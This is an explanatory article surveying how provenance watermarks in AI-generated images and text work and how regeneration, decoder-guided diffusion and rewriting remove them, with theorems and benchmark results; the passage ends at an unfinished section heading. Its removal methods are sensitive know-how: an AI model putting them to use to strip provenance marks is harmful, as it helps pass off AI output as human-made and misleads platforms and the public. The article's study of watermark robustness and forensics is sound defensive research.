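# How Output-Steering Techniques Remove Provenance Watermarks from AI-Generated Images and Text

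## How provenance watermarks work and what output steering is

A provenance watermark is a hidden signal in an image or text that indicates it was generated by AI. People should not notice the signal, but a matching detector with the right key should find it reliably. Output steering is any method that changes what a generative model produces, whether during generation, by reprocessing the finished output or by further training. Developers built these methods to make outputs better, safer or easier to control, but many of them also disturb the small statistical patterns that make up a watermark. As a result, even an ordinary editing tool can remove the watermark from an image or text.

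Hidden watermarks are now widely used. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's SynthID system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by late 2025. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, then began extending its provenance work to text in the European Union in October. Information Age reported that the text watermark for Anthropic's Claude is also a version of SynthID. Claude's watermark acts when the model picks its next word, and InfoQ (2026) notes that it records nothing about the customer or the prompt.

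Watermarking marks an output in advance, while detection involves guessing afterwards whether a machine made it. The best detection method known to Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues when they wrote *The Stable Signature* (2023) caught half of generated images while wrongly flagging about one in a hundred real ones. At that rate, a platform receiving a billion images a day would wrongly flag about ten million of them to find half of the generated ones. A watermark can also identify which system made an image, which even a perfect detector usually could not do.

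### Visible labels and provenance metadata

A visible label, such as a logo in the corner or a caption reading "made with AI", is meant for people to see. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, distinguishes these labels from the signals that its checking tool looks for. European law also has separate rules for visible labels. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a duty to label deepfakes clearly from 2 August 2026, regardless of any hidden marks in the file.

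Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin attached to a file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. A record can include which tool made the file, when, and who vouches for it. Its cryptographic signature lets a reader check that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The metadata is easily lost because it is stored separately from the pixels. OpenAI lists uploading, downloading, changing the file format, resizing and taking a screenshot as common ways to lose it. A watermark holds far less information, but it is part of the image or text itself, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata.

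Large providers therefore use both. The EU's code of practice generally asks signatories to do the same, because no single technique currently satisfies the law for images, audio or video, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

### Three places for an image watermark

Most research on image watermarks concerns diffusion models, which Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, describe as the dominant type of image generator. To train one, engineers mix random noise into pictures, a little at a time, until nothing of the picture remains. After t steps the mixture is

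x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean picture, ε is random noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in such a mixture. Generation starts from pure noise; the network estimates the noise, the software takes part of it away, and the two repeat this until a picture emerges, with the user's prompt influencing every estimate. Latent diffusion models, the kind behind Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture (the latent), which a decoder network finally turns into pixels. Under a common sampling rule, DDIM, no fresh randomness enters on the way, so the starting noise and the prompt fix the result. The same rule can run in reverse, from a finished picture back to roughly the noise it came from.

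A pixel watermark is a small pattern added to a finished image. An early version stored its message in the lowest-order bit of each pixel, where the eye misses it but routine processing scrambles it. Current systems train two networks together. An encoder adds the pattern, and a decoder learns to find it after changes such as cropping, compression and colour shifts. Developers cap how far the encoder may alter the picture, and under that cap, improving robustness, image quality or message length means giving up some of the others. Cao and colleagues class SynthID-Image, a pixel watermark, with methods that work during generation, but Gowal and colleagues, who built it, say they apply it afterwards because a single mark then works for every current and future Google model. The version for outside partners hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

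An initial-noise watermark is a pattern placed in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one. The method takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and writes concentric rings into the low-frequency centre. The model then generates the image as usual. Rotating the image leaves the rings unchanged because they are circular. To check a suspect image, the model's owner runs generation backwards to recover an approximate copy of the starting noise, then measures how far the centre of its Fourier transform differs from the secret rings. The owner needs neither the prompt nor the strength of any guidance the user applied. The watermark slightly changes how the scene is arranged, as any other random start would, rather than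 adding a pattern over the pixels.

Tree-Ring can show only that a mark is present, and its rings shift the noise slightly away from the distribution the model was trained on. Later designs address both problems. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) uses a cryptographic key to choose whether each noise value is positive or negative, so that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked noise from ordinary noise. Cao and colleagues put that scheme's capacity at up to 2,500 bits. Every check still requires running a diffusion model in reverse, which will take substantial compute if, as Gowal and colleagues expect, platforms run detectors several orders of magnitude more often than generators add marks.

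A weight-embedded watermark is built into a model's parameters during training, so the model's outputs carry the mark without a separate step. Stable Signature, a method by Fernandez and colleagues, does this by retraining the decoder. This approach is meant for openly released models, because users can skip a separate watermarking step. The original Stable Diffusion code, for example, added its mark after generation, and anyone who downloaded the code could leave that step out. A weight-embedded mark is specific to one model, so a new architecture needs new training.

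### The green-list watermark for text

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a green-list watermark, which makes a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary slightly more likely at each word. (Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but this paragraph calls them all words.) Before each word, the software applies a hash function, a fixed scrambling rule, to the previous word. The result seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a small bonus to the model's score for every green word, and the model picks the next word as usual.

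The bonus matters only when several words would fit about equally well, in which case it makes the model more likely to pick a green one. After "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama", whether or not it is green, so the bonus changes almost nothing.

A detector that knows the hashing rule can rebuild every list from the text alone, without access to the model, and count the green words. The score is

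z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the count of green words, T the length of the text and g the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the surplus of green words over what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Take 200 words with g = 0.5. An unmarked text should have about 100 green words, give or take 7. If the detector counts 150, then z = 50 / 7.07, or about 7, and the odds of an unmarked text scoring that high are below one in a trillion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the alarm at z = 4, which corresponds to about three false positives in 100,000.

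Length counts for a lot. A 50-word extract with the same three-quarters share of green words scores only about 3.5 and passes unflagged.

In the paper's own test on roughly 500 texts of 200 tokens each, watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, above the roughly 128 needed for detection, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. It mostly missed passages where the model had little freedom in choosing words, often because it was reciting something memorised. Computer code is hard to watermark for the same reason. Repetition can cause false positives, because a human text that keeps using a word pair whose second word is green accumulates green tokens. Counting each pair only once prevents this.

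Scattered edits do little to weaken the watermark. Suppose every word of a 1,000-word text is green and an opponent who knows the lists changes 200 words in the most damaging way. Each change can turn two words red, because a word also determines the list for the next one, so up to 400 words turn red. The remaining 600 green words still give a z-score of 6.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that an opponent has to alter at least a quarter of a long text, and rewriting tools routinely change far more than that.

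*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) still uses the score unchanged to analyse detection. SynthID's text version picks words by tournament sampling instead of using the bonus, but its detector also looks for a statistical surplus that the secret key defines.

### Detection as a statistical test

All these detectors compute the probability that an unmarked item would match the key at least as well as the tested item does, and flag the item when that probability falls below a limit set in advance. A false positive is an unmarked item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a marked item that it misses.

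When a watermark carries a message, the detector measures the match by counting correct bits. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 32-bit messages. An unmarked image should match about 16 of those bits by chance. Requiring 23 matches gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, compared with 2.5% for 22 matches and 0.35% for 24. A 1% rate is tolerable in a laboratory but too high for a large platform, so Fernandez and colleagues require 41 matches out of 48 to hold false positives to one in a million.

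The coin-flip assumption may not hold. Fernandez and colleagues found that their extractor's bits on unmarked images were biased and correlated, and they had to correct the extractor before the formula applied. Gowal and colleagues dropped the assumption for SynthID-Image and instead compare an image's score with those of held-out images whose watermark status they know. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) proves that the chance of falsely flagging any image made independently of the key stays below whatever rate the operator picks. The proof does not guarantee that the mark will survive editing.

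Two measures recur in experiments on removal. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of marked items caught when the detector may wrongly flag a stated share of unmarked ones. The bit error rate is the share of a hidden message's bits read wrongly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. (Many papers give its complement, bit accuracy.)

The two can differ widely. With a 32-bit message and independent errors, a bit error rate of 0.1 leaves about 29 bits correct, and a detector that needs 23 will almost always flag the image. Yet all 32 bits arrive intact only about 3% of the time, a serious problem if the message identifies the model or the user and has no error correction. At a bit error rate of 0.3, the same detector misses about half of the marked images. A removal method can therefore succeed long before it reduces the message to noise, and a bit error rate is little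 guide to how many marks a platform would still catch unless the detection threshold is also stated.

### The families of output steering

Guidance adjusts each step of image generation toward or away from a chosen property. It is usually used to make images follow the prompt more closely, and safety teams also use it to keep out unwanted content. Because guidance changes the path from starting noise to finished image, it can affect watermarks that a detector recovers by retracing that path.

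Regeneration means adding noise to an image, or compressing it into a model's internal form, and having the model redraw it. The model keeps what looks like part of the picture and drops a faint pixel pattern that doesn't. The technique grew out of image denoising. Zhao and colleagues say watermark removal is similar to purification, a defence that cleans an image of tiny malicious changes that make a classifier mislabel it, except that watermark removal is an attack. They also find it ironic that the advances in image generation that created the need for hidden marks make those marks easier to remove.

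Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. People fine-tune image models to teach them a style, a subject, or a task such as filling in a missing region, and they fine-tune language models to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, where a weight-embedded watermark is stored.

In rewriting, a person or a second model corrects a text's grammar, changes its tone, shortens it or translates it. Either one chooses new words without using the green lists, so the green share drifts back towards g. If a rewrite leaves 110 green words in the 200-word example, z drops from 7 to 1.4, and the detector doesn't flag the text.

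Developers combine models to improve accuracy or add a safety check. They may average two models' word predictions, use one model to select among another's drafts, or merge two sets of parameters. A word that would have been selected because of the green bonus can then be replaced by one that the other model scores higher.

### Accidental loss, deliberate removal and levels of access

Incidental loss occurs when ordinary use of a tool unintentionally removes a watermark. OpenAI's help pages list compression, cropping, noise, edits and format conversion as causes. Engineers prepare for this by choosing a range of everyday changes and requiring the watermark to survive them on average. The SynthID-Image team chose 30 basic changes, all of which a phone or social media app can make. To resist deliberate removal, a watermark must meet a harder standard and survive the worst change an opponent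 can find. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that training for this worst case remains largely unsolved.

Researchers usually count a deliberate removal as successful when the detector finds no watermark and the image still looks good. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a remover also wants deniability, and finds that current removal tools leave a detectable trace of their own, which can help investigators who look for it. A watermark detector alone cannot distinguish a user who cropped a picture from a forger who deliberately removed the watermark, since it finds no signal in either file. OpenAI's public checker therefore gives an inconclusive result when it finds no signal.

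The difficulty of removing a watermark depends on what the remover has access to. A remover who has only the output is in the weakest position. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker like this, who has the marked image and any other software but does not know the watermarking scheme and cannot consult the detector. Even this limited access can be enough, as *One Prompt Is Enough* (2026) reports that a single request to a public image editor can disrupt hidden messages and still return a usable picture.

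Detector access is stronger because it lets an attacker query a watermark detector, or see its internals, while altering an item. Even a yes-or-no answer permits trial and error, and a confidence score or the decoded message speeds up the search considerably. Providers face a tradeoff, because a mark has limited public use if people cannot check it. OpenAI has opened both a web page and a programming interface for checks. Operators can cap the number of queries, which is one of the measures that Gowal and colleagues discuss. Their stated aim is to make attacks without inside knowledge too expensive to run at scale.

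The strongest of these positions is having the model's weights. Someone with the weights can retrain the generator so that all its later outputs lack the watermark, whereas the other positions require work on each image or text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but getting those of a model behind a company's interface takes a leak or theft.

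## Diffusion regeneration and pixel watermarks

Regeneration erases many pixel watermarks. It began as purification, a defence against tiny pixel changes that fool image classifiers. Early purification used older kinds of generative model and usually protected classifiers less well than training them on altered images did.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds a moderate amount of noise to a picture and has a diffusion model redraw it. They proved that clean and altered pictures become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. The defender needs enough noise to drown out the alteration, but not so much that it destroys what the picture shows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, DiffPure raised classifiers' accuracy under attack by up to 7.7 percentage points compared with training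 them on altered pictures.

Someone can use DiffPure without knowing what the attack is, because the diffusion model has learned only what ordinary pictures look like. For the same reason, they can use regeneration to remove a pixel watermark without knowing how the watermark works.

### A limit on every detector

Zhao and colleagues described a general form of regeneration and proved a limit on how well any detector can find the watermark afterwards. An encoder converts the marked image into a list of numbers, the software adds random noise to those numbers, and a generative model or other denoiser turns the result back into an image. The encoder can also leave the image unchanged, in which case the software adds the noise directly to the pixels.

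Let D be the furthest that the watermark moves an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Let L be the most by which the encoder stretches that change; a value below 1 means that the encoder shrinks it. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise. If a detector wrongly flags a share a of unmarked images after the same regeneration, then

share of marked images missed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − LD/s)

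where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation. In words, once the noise is about as large as the change the watermark makes to the encoded image, no detector can catch many marked images without also flagging many unmarked ones. The limit applies even to a detector that holds the secret key, and to watermarks that nobody has invented yet.

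The proof starts from the encoded versions of the marked image and its unmarked original, which lie at most LD apart. Noise spreads each of them into a bell-shaped cloud of possible results. Only the direction that joins the two centres helps a detector to tell the clouds apart, so the task is no easier than telling apart two bell curves whose centres are LD/s standard deviations apart. Redrawing the image can't make the task easier, because processing data never adds information about where the data came from. Privacy researchers use the same mathematics to limit what a noisy statistic can reveal about one person. (The proof in the appendix divides by s² in places where it should divide by s, but the theorem itself is stated correctly.)

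When LD/s = 1, the centre of the marked curve is one standard deviation above the centre of the unmarked curve. To wrongly flag only 1% of unmarked images, a detector needs a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked centre, which is 1.33 above the marked centre. About 9% of marked images exceed that threshold, and no detector can catch a larger share at this false-positive rate. This ceiling is about 3% at a ratio of 0.5, 37% at a ratio of 2, and 95% at a ratio of 4.

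Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a similar limit at about the same time. Their theorem concerns the sum of two error rates, the share of marked images missed and the share of unmarked images flagged, after a diffusion model has cleaned both groups. In the notation above, the sum is at least

1 − erf(W / (2√2 · s))

where W measures how far apart the marked and unmarked images are as groups, and erf is the Gauss error function. If W equals s, the two rates add up to at least 62%, compared with 100% for blind guessing. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues gives the same figure when LD equals s.

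### Image quality and the theorem's reach

Anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the picture, so Zhao and colleagues also proved a result about quality. Suppose a denoiser receives a noisy copy of the unmarked original and returns an image within a certain distance of that original, except with a small failure probability δ. If it receives a noisy copy of the marked image instead, it still returns an image within the same distance of the unmarked original, and its failure probability is at most

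e^((LD/s)²) · √δ

With LD/s = 1 and δ equal to one in a million, that comes to about 0.27%. The two noisy copies are so alike that a denoiser can't do well on one and badly on the other.

This result guarantees only that the watermark adds little to the damage the denoiser would have done anyway, so the image may still be poor. That damage tends to grow with the noise. Because a strong watermark takes more noise to remove, removing it more completely usually makes the image less faithful to the original.

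Both theorems are useful only when D is small compared with the noise that a picture can withstand. Pixel watermarks meet this condition because their designers limit the pixel changes to keep the mark invisible. Initial-noise watermarks such as Tree-Ring don't, because they rearrange the scene, which makes D very large. Enough noise to bring LD/s down to 1 would also destroy the picture. The theorems therefore give no useful guarantee for these watermarks, and only experiments can show whether they survive.

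L is also uncertain when the encoder is a neural network. Researchers can calculate it for one image and one watermark, but a limit that covered every case might be too loose to use. A designer could raise L by shaping the watermark to match the small changes to which a particular encoder is most sensitive. That would help protect the watermark against regeneration through that encoder, but not against noise added directly to the pixels. Neural encoders considerably shrank the changes made by the watermarks that Zhao and colleagues measured.

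### The 2023 experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested regeneration on 500 photographs and 500 images that they generated with Stable Diffusion. They used four pixel watermarks:

- DwtDctSvd, a signal-processing method from 2008 and the default watermark in Stable Diffusion.
- RivaGAN, which uses a pair of competing neural networks to train the watermark.
- SSL, which hides its message in the features of a network trained on unlabelled images.
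- StegaStamp, which its designers built to survive printing and rephotographing.

The team compared three regeneration tools with ordinary changes to brightness, contrast, compression, noise and blur. One tool was a diffusion model, and the other two were neural networks made to compress image files. The team set each detector to a false-positive rate of about 1%.

Regeneration removed more than 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL marks, and it removed more of them than the ordinary changes did for the same amount of damage to the picture. On photographs marked with DwtDctSvd, the real detector did even worse than the theorem's limit. This can happen because the limit applies to the best possible detector, and DwtDctSvd's detector wasn't designed to read regenerated images.

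StegaStamp resisted removal much better. Only the diffusion model removed it effectively, and only with a lot of noise, which lowered the quality of the result. But StegaStamp itself visibly blurred the images. Its average score for closeness to the original photograph was 28.5 decibels, compared with 40.6 for RivaGAN. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this means a typical change of about 10 brightness levels per pixel for StegaStamp and 2.4 for RivaGAN. StegaStamp's D is about four times as large, so if L is the same, a remover needs about four times as much noise for the same guarantee. The theorem predicts this tradeoff between invisibility and resistance.

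The compression networks' images scored well on similarity to the originals but looked blurrier than the diffusion model's, since blur barely affects the standard similarity scores. A website that adopted this kind of compression to save storage could unintentionally strip the three weaker watermarks from every image it handled.

### What later benchmarks found

The marks in that experiment date from 2008 to 2021, and later researchers have tested a wider range. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested three watermarks against 26 kinds of alteration and removal, at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. The three represent the main types of watermark: StegaStamp (pixel), Tree-Ring (initial-noise) and Stable Signature (weight-embedded). The table gives the share of marked images that the detectors still caught, averaged over the strengths tested.

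| Change to the image | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 79% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Rotation | 59% | 38% | 36% |
| Neural compression | 52% | 83% | 100% |
| One diffusion regeneration | 0.1% | 61% | 94% |
| Four diffusion regenerations in a row | 0% | 44% | 91% |

A single diffusion regeneration removed almost all of Stable Signature's watermark. The generator's retrained decoder adds the watermark, and regeneration passes the image through a different decoder, which doesn't add it. Storing a watermark in a model's weights doesn't protect it from this kind of removal, because the output still carries the mark as a faint pixel pattern.

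The *WAVES* result for Tree-Ring contradicts earlier work. Zhao and colleagues found that at least 99.8% of Tree-Ring marks survived diffusion regeneration, and proposed such marks as a possible defence. Saberi and colleagues also found that diffusion cleaning did not defeat Tree-Ring. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Zhao's team tried one strength of regeneration on Tree-Ring and allowed ten times as many false positives, while *WAVES* averaged over a range of strengths. Neither result conflicts with the theorem, because it makes no useful prediction for a mark that changes the picture so much.

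StegaStamp resisted regeneration, averaging 94%, but rotating the image defeated it more than half the time. These averages depend on which attack strengths a benchmark includes, so the ranking of the watermarks is more reliable than the percentages.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, testing 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration and removal and processing more than 2.8 million images. Regeneration with FLUX, a newer image generator, was among the most destructive treatments. For most marks added after generation, it pushed the bit error rate towards 0.5 and detection towards zero. The regenerated images scored at or near the top of everything tested on automated quality measures that don't use the original image. StegaStamp and the newer Robust-Wide were the most resilient of the marks added after generation.

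DiffPure did relatively little damage to the watermarks in *WARP*, although Saberi and colleagues had used the same diffusion models against faint watermarks in 2023 and reduced the detectors for some of them to little better than guessing. A method tuned to clean up tiny attacks on classifiers evidently doesn't remove every kind of watermark, many of which have structure spread across the whole image. Tools for restoring and enlarging photographs also erased some marks in *WARP*, though less effectively than purpose-built removers. People use these tools to improve old or blurry pictures, so removing a watermark would usually be incidental.

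Image size matters less for regeneration than for milder treatments such as purification. Many detectors shrink an image to a fixed size before reading it, which averages out fine disturbances in a large picture. As the images grew from 299 pixels square to roughly 2,000 pixels wide, the average bit error rate fell from 0.17 to 0.09 for purification methods but only from 0.37 to 0.31 for regeneration. The drop was smaller because regeneration replaces the picture's content, and shrinking the image can't restore the original.

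Message length strongly affects how many watermarked images a platform can still detect after regeneration. If regeneration flips 30% of the bits at random and the platform allows one false positive per 10,000 unmarked images, a detector for a 30-bit watermark needs at least 26 correct bits and catches only about 3% of marked images. A detector for a 256-bit watermark can tolerate a much larger share of wrong bits and catches over 99%. Newer methods often use longer messages, but packing too many bits into the same faint pattern makes each bit easier to flip.

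Some newer watermarks survive older forms of regeneration. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that simple regeneration failed against two of them, VINE and SleeperMark, and that regeneration through a compression-style network left an average of 80% of the bits correct across eight watermarks. The 2023 result therefore doesn't mean that every regeneration tool removes every pixel watermark. The theorem still applies to these marks, but a remover may need more noise than the picture can withstand, or a better image generator to repair the damage, and the FLUX results show that generators keep improving.

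Abud and colleagues recommend adding the watermark during generation wherever possible, because only watermarks added this way reliably survived regeneration in their tests. Stable Signature also adds its watermark during generation, but that watermark almost disappeared in *WAVES*, so the advice is too broad if it includes this method. The two methods that Abud and colleagues say held up best, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, both place the watermark in the starting noise.

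### Traces that removal leaves behind

Defenders can also look for signs of the removal itself. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* tests this idea on six removers, including the 2023 diffusion method of Zhao and colleagues. For that method and two others, the researchers took about 158,000 photographs, artworks and generated images and put half of them through the remover. They then trained a separate standard image classifier for each remover to tell the processed images from the clean ones. Both groups included images with light edits such as cropping, blurring and recompression, so that the classifier couldn't treat an ordinary edit as evidence of removal.

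With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, each classifier caught at least 99% of the images that had been through its remover. A single classifier trained on all six removers caught 97.6%. The researchers also checked 750 outputs from five of the removers one by one. Only one was a full success, meaning that it lost the watermark, stayed close to the marked image and escaped the classifier.

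The 2023 method contributed little to that test because it rarely removed the watermark. The images carried the cryptographic initial-noise mark from *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, and the method removed it from only 2 of 186. Guided regeneration, which uses the original's layout and colours to control the redrawing, removed it from 334 of 500. The classifiers detected more than 99% of both methods' outputs, so the processing leaves the trace whether or not it removes the watermark.

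The researchers checked several ways a classifier could score well without detecting watermark removal itself. In the test of UnMarker, a remover that alters pixels directly, the processed files were larger than the clean ones, and file size alone was a fair guide to which were which. When the researchers saved every image as an uncompressed file of the same size, the classifier's accuracy did not change. For the five removers that use a generative model, they also made harmless images with a lighter version of the same processing. The classifiers wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of these. This suggests that they rarely mistake light processing for watermark removal, but the real removers process images more heavily. The classifiers may still be recognising heavy generative processing in general, including processing unrelated to watermarks.

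Moderate JPEG compression makes watermark removal harder to detect. After compression, the classifier for UnMarker still caught 93% of UnMarker's outputs at a 1% false-positive rate, but at a 0.1% rate the share fell from 98% to 28%. Each classifier was also trained on many examples from the remover it was meant to detect, and the study doesn't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar one. When the researchers altered the outputs of guided regeneration to fool one fixed classifier, 99.97% of them got past it, although a newly trained classifier could again separate them from clean images.

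*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* proves that a remover can leave no trace in an idealised case, where it replaces only the detail that carries the watermark and samples the new detail from the same distribution as in clean images. Nobody yet knows how to build such a remover for Stable Diffusion.

False accusations are a more immediate problem. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 1,000 have been through a known remover. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 990 altered images and about 9,990 others, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores for screening, not as proof of malicious removal.

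Even a correct flag shows only that someone processed the image in a certain way. According to the removal theorem, with enough noise, no detector can reliably tell a regenerated watermarked image from a regenerated unmarked one. The forensic classifiers instead distinguish regenerated images from images that nobody has regenerated, which is much easier. A real photograph that its owner cleaned up with a diffusion tool could therefore trigger the same flag as an AI-generated image whose pixel watermark someone erased.

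*RemTraceNet* (2026), another forensic detector, has similar limits. It can test whether an image shows traces of a particular removal tool if other evidence already points to that tool. The paper does not test whether the detector can distinguish malicious removal from every kind of harmless editing. The detector also can't recover a damaged message or identify the owner, so an investigator who finds traces of removal still doesn't know which system made the image.

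## Guidance that can add a watermark or suppress it

Guidance pushes every step of generation in a chosen direction, so it can act on a watermark directly, whereas regeneration removes one as a side effect of redrawing the picture. When a watermark decoder supplies that direction, guidance can add a mark to an image or suppress an existing one. The mark usually survives guidance from an ordinary text prompt.

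### How guidance works

A diffusion model's noise estimate also shows how to make a noisy picture more probable. If ε(x_t) is the network's estimate at step t, then

∇ log p(x_t) = −ε(x_t) / √(1 − a_t)

where p(x_t) is the probability of the noisy picture x_t, and ∇ (the gradient) gives the direction in which a small change raises a quantity fastest. The minus sign is there because taking noise away makes the picture more probable.

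Suppose a user wants pictures with some property y, such as containing a dog, and has a classifier that estimates p(y | x_t), the probability that a noisy picture has that property. By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | y) equals p(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

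Converting this back into a noise estimate, and multiplying the classifier's part by a strength w, gives classifier guidance, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced in 2021:

ε̂(x_t) = ε(x_t) − w · √(1 − a_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

With w = 0 the classifier has no effect. A larger w makes the property more pronounced, and a negative w steers the output away from it.

The drawback is that somebody has to train a classifier that can read noisy pictures. Classifier-free guidance avoids this by running the image model twice at each step, once with the user's prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅:

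ε̂(x_t) = ε(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅))

By Bayes' rule again, the difference in brackets replaces the classifier's gradient. It points towards pictures that fit the prompt better than pictures in general do. A guidance scale s of 1 gives the model's ordinary response to the prompt, and Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 exaggerates that response considerably.

### Writing a mark with the decoder's gradient

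A watermark decoder is also a classifier, since it sorts images by the message they carry. Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, use existing decoders to guide generation. At each step, their software works out what the finished image would look like, runs the decoder on it and measures the mismatch

L = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the decoder's raw output and the pattern for the intended message. L is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for an unrelated image. The software then traces back through the decoder to find how each number in the latent affects L, and shifts the noise estimate to make L smaller. (The paper's formula gives the shift a minus sign, which is right for a probability that should rise but wrong for a mismatch that should fall.)

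The image model needs no retraining, and the finished image differs from the unmarked version only in small details of tone, colour or shape. Gesny and colleagues tested three image models with 1,000 prompts. Using Stable Signature's decoder at a false positive rate of one in ten billion, they detected 98% to 99% of the marks added by guidance, compared with 49% to 57% of those added by Stable Signature's own retrained generator. These figures are averages over unaltered images and images altered by, for example, compression or cropping.

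Guidance can also make up for a decoder's weaknesses. Stable Signature's decoder normally fails on images rotated by 90 degrees. If the software includes a rotated copy of the image when it calculates the gradient, the mark is much easier to read after rotation. The guided mark also survives a pass through the image model's original encoder and decoder, a process that easily removes an ordinary Stable Signature mark.

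The main drawback is computing time. One of the models, Sana, normally takes 25 steps to make an image, and full guidance raises that to 325. Guiding only the last 15 steps takes 130 steps in total, and the watermark can then carry about 178 reliable bits, roughly as many as the same decoder's usual pixel watermark. Guiding only the last five reduces that to about 15 bits.

### Reversing the direction

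If g is the gradient of the decoder's match score, a small change δ to the image changes the score by approximately g · δ. Moving the image a small distance h along g therefore strengthens the watermark by raising the score by about h|g|, and moving it the same distance in the opposite direction weakens the watermark by lowering the score by about the same amount.

To calculate g, a remover normally needs the decoder's weights. The latent of a Stable Diffusion 2.1 image contains 16,384 numbers, and one backward pass through the decoder shows how each affects the score. A public checker that only answers yes or no doesn't provide this information. TrustMark, a pixel watermark made for provenance, has a public decoder so that anyone can check an image, but this also lets removers calculate g.

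*Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (Ni, Carter and colleagues, 2025) compared regeneration with and without a decoder's guidance. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Vanishing Watermarks* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison. Emily Davis and Finn Carter co-wrote all three papers, which share most of their methods and arguments, so the papers count as one body of evidence. The table shows how often the decoder recovered the full message from VINE, a watermark designed to survive editing by generative models.

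| Paper | JPEG compression | Unguided regeneration | Guided regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, October 2025 | 80% | 18% | 0% |
| Ni and colleagues, November 2025 | over 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues, February 2026 | 96.4% | 24.5% | 1.6% |

Guo and colleagues define their 24.5% as the share of messages decoded correctly, but they sometimes describe it as the share of bits that survived. It can't be the share of bits, because guessing alone would get half of them right. The November paper reports that unguided regeneration left 20% of messages intact and 60.4% of bits correct. If the intact messages account for a fifth of the images, the rest matched only about 50.5% of their bits on average. Regeneration therefore seems to have left VINE's message whole in some images and unreadable in most others.

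Guidance reduced image quality somewhat. In the October paper, the VINE images' average similarity to the originals fell from 29.4 to 26.0 decibels, so the typical change per pixel rose from about 9 brightness levels to 13.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The papers report different survival rates for VINE under the same JPEG setting. The November paper describes its unguided test as regenerating the content completely, with the original used only as a source of noise, which is hard to reconcile with its report of images almost identical to the originals. Its StegaStamp decoder read only 55% of bits correctly after unguided regeneration, whereas the *WAVES* benchmark still detected 94% of StegaStamp marks. A related paper, *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026), describes its three watermarks as those "emphasized in the prompt", which suggests that a language model wrote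 at least part of it. The finding that guidance helps removal is more believable, since a remover who can see the decoder's gradient has more information than one who can't.

These papers also argue mathematically that regeneration must eventually erase the message. The November version states the assumptions most fully:

- The watermark makes only a small, bounded change to the latent.
- The message is independent of what the picture shows.
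- The regenerated image depends on the noisy one almost entirely through its visible content.
- The noise increases until nothing of the original remains.

The conclusion follows, but the third assumption is nearly the same as assuming that the model won't redraw the watermark. Under the last assumption, the picture is lost along with the message. Zhao and colleagues' regeneration theorem is more useful because it gives a limit for a specific amount of noise. Neither argument covers guided removal, for which the evidence is experimental.

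A watermark may still be present after guided removal even if the decoder can't read it. Watermark decoders are neural networks, and small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool them much as they fool other image classifiers, so a different decoder might still find the mark.

### Estimating a mark without its decoder

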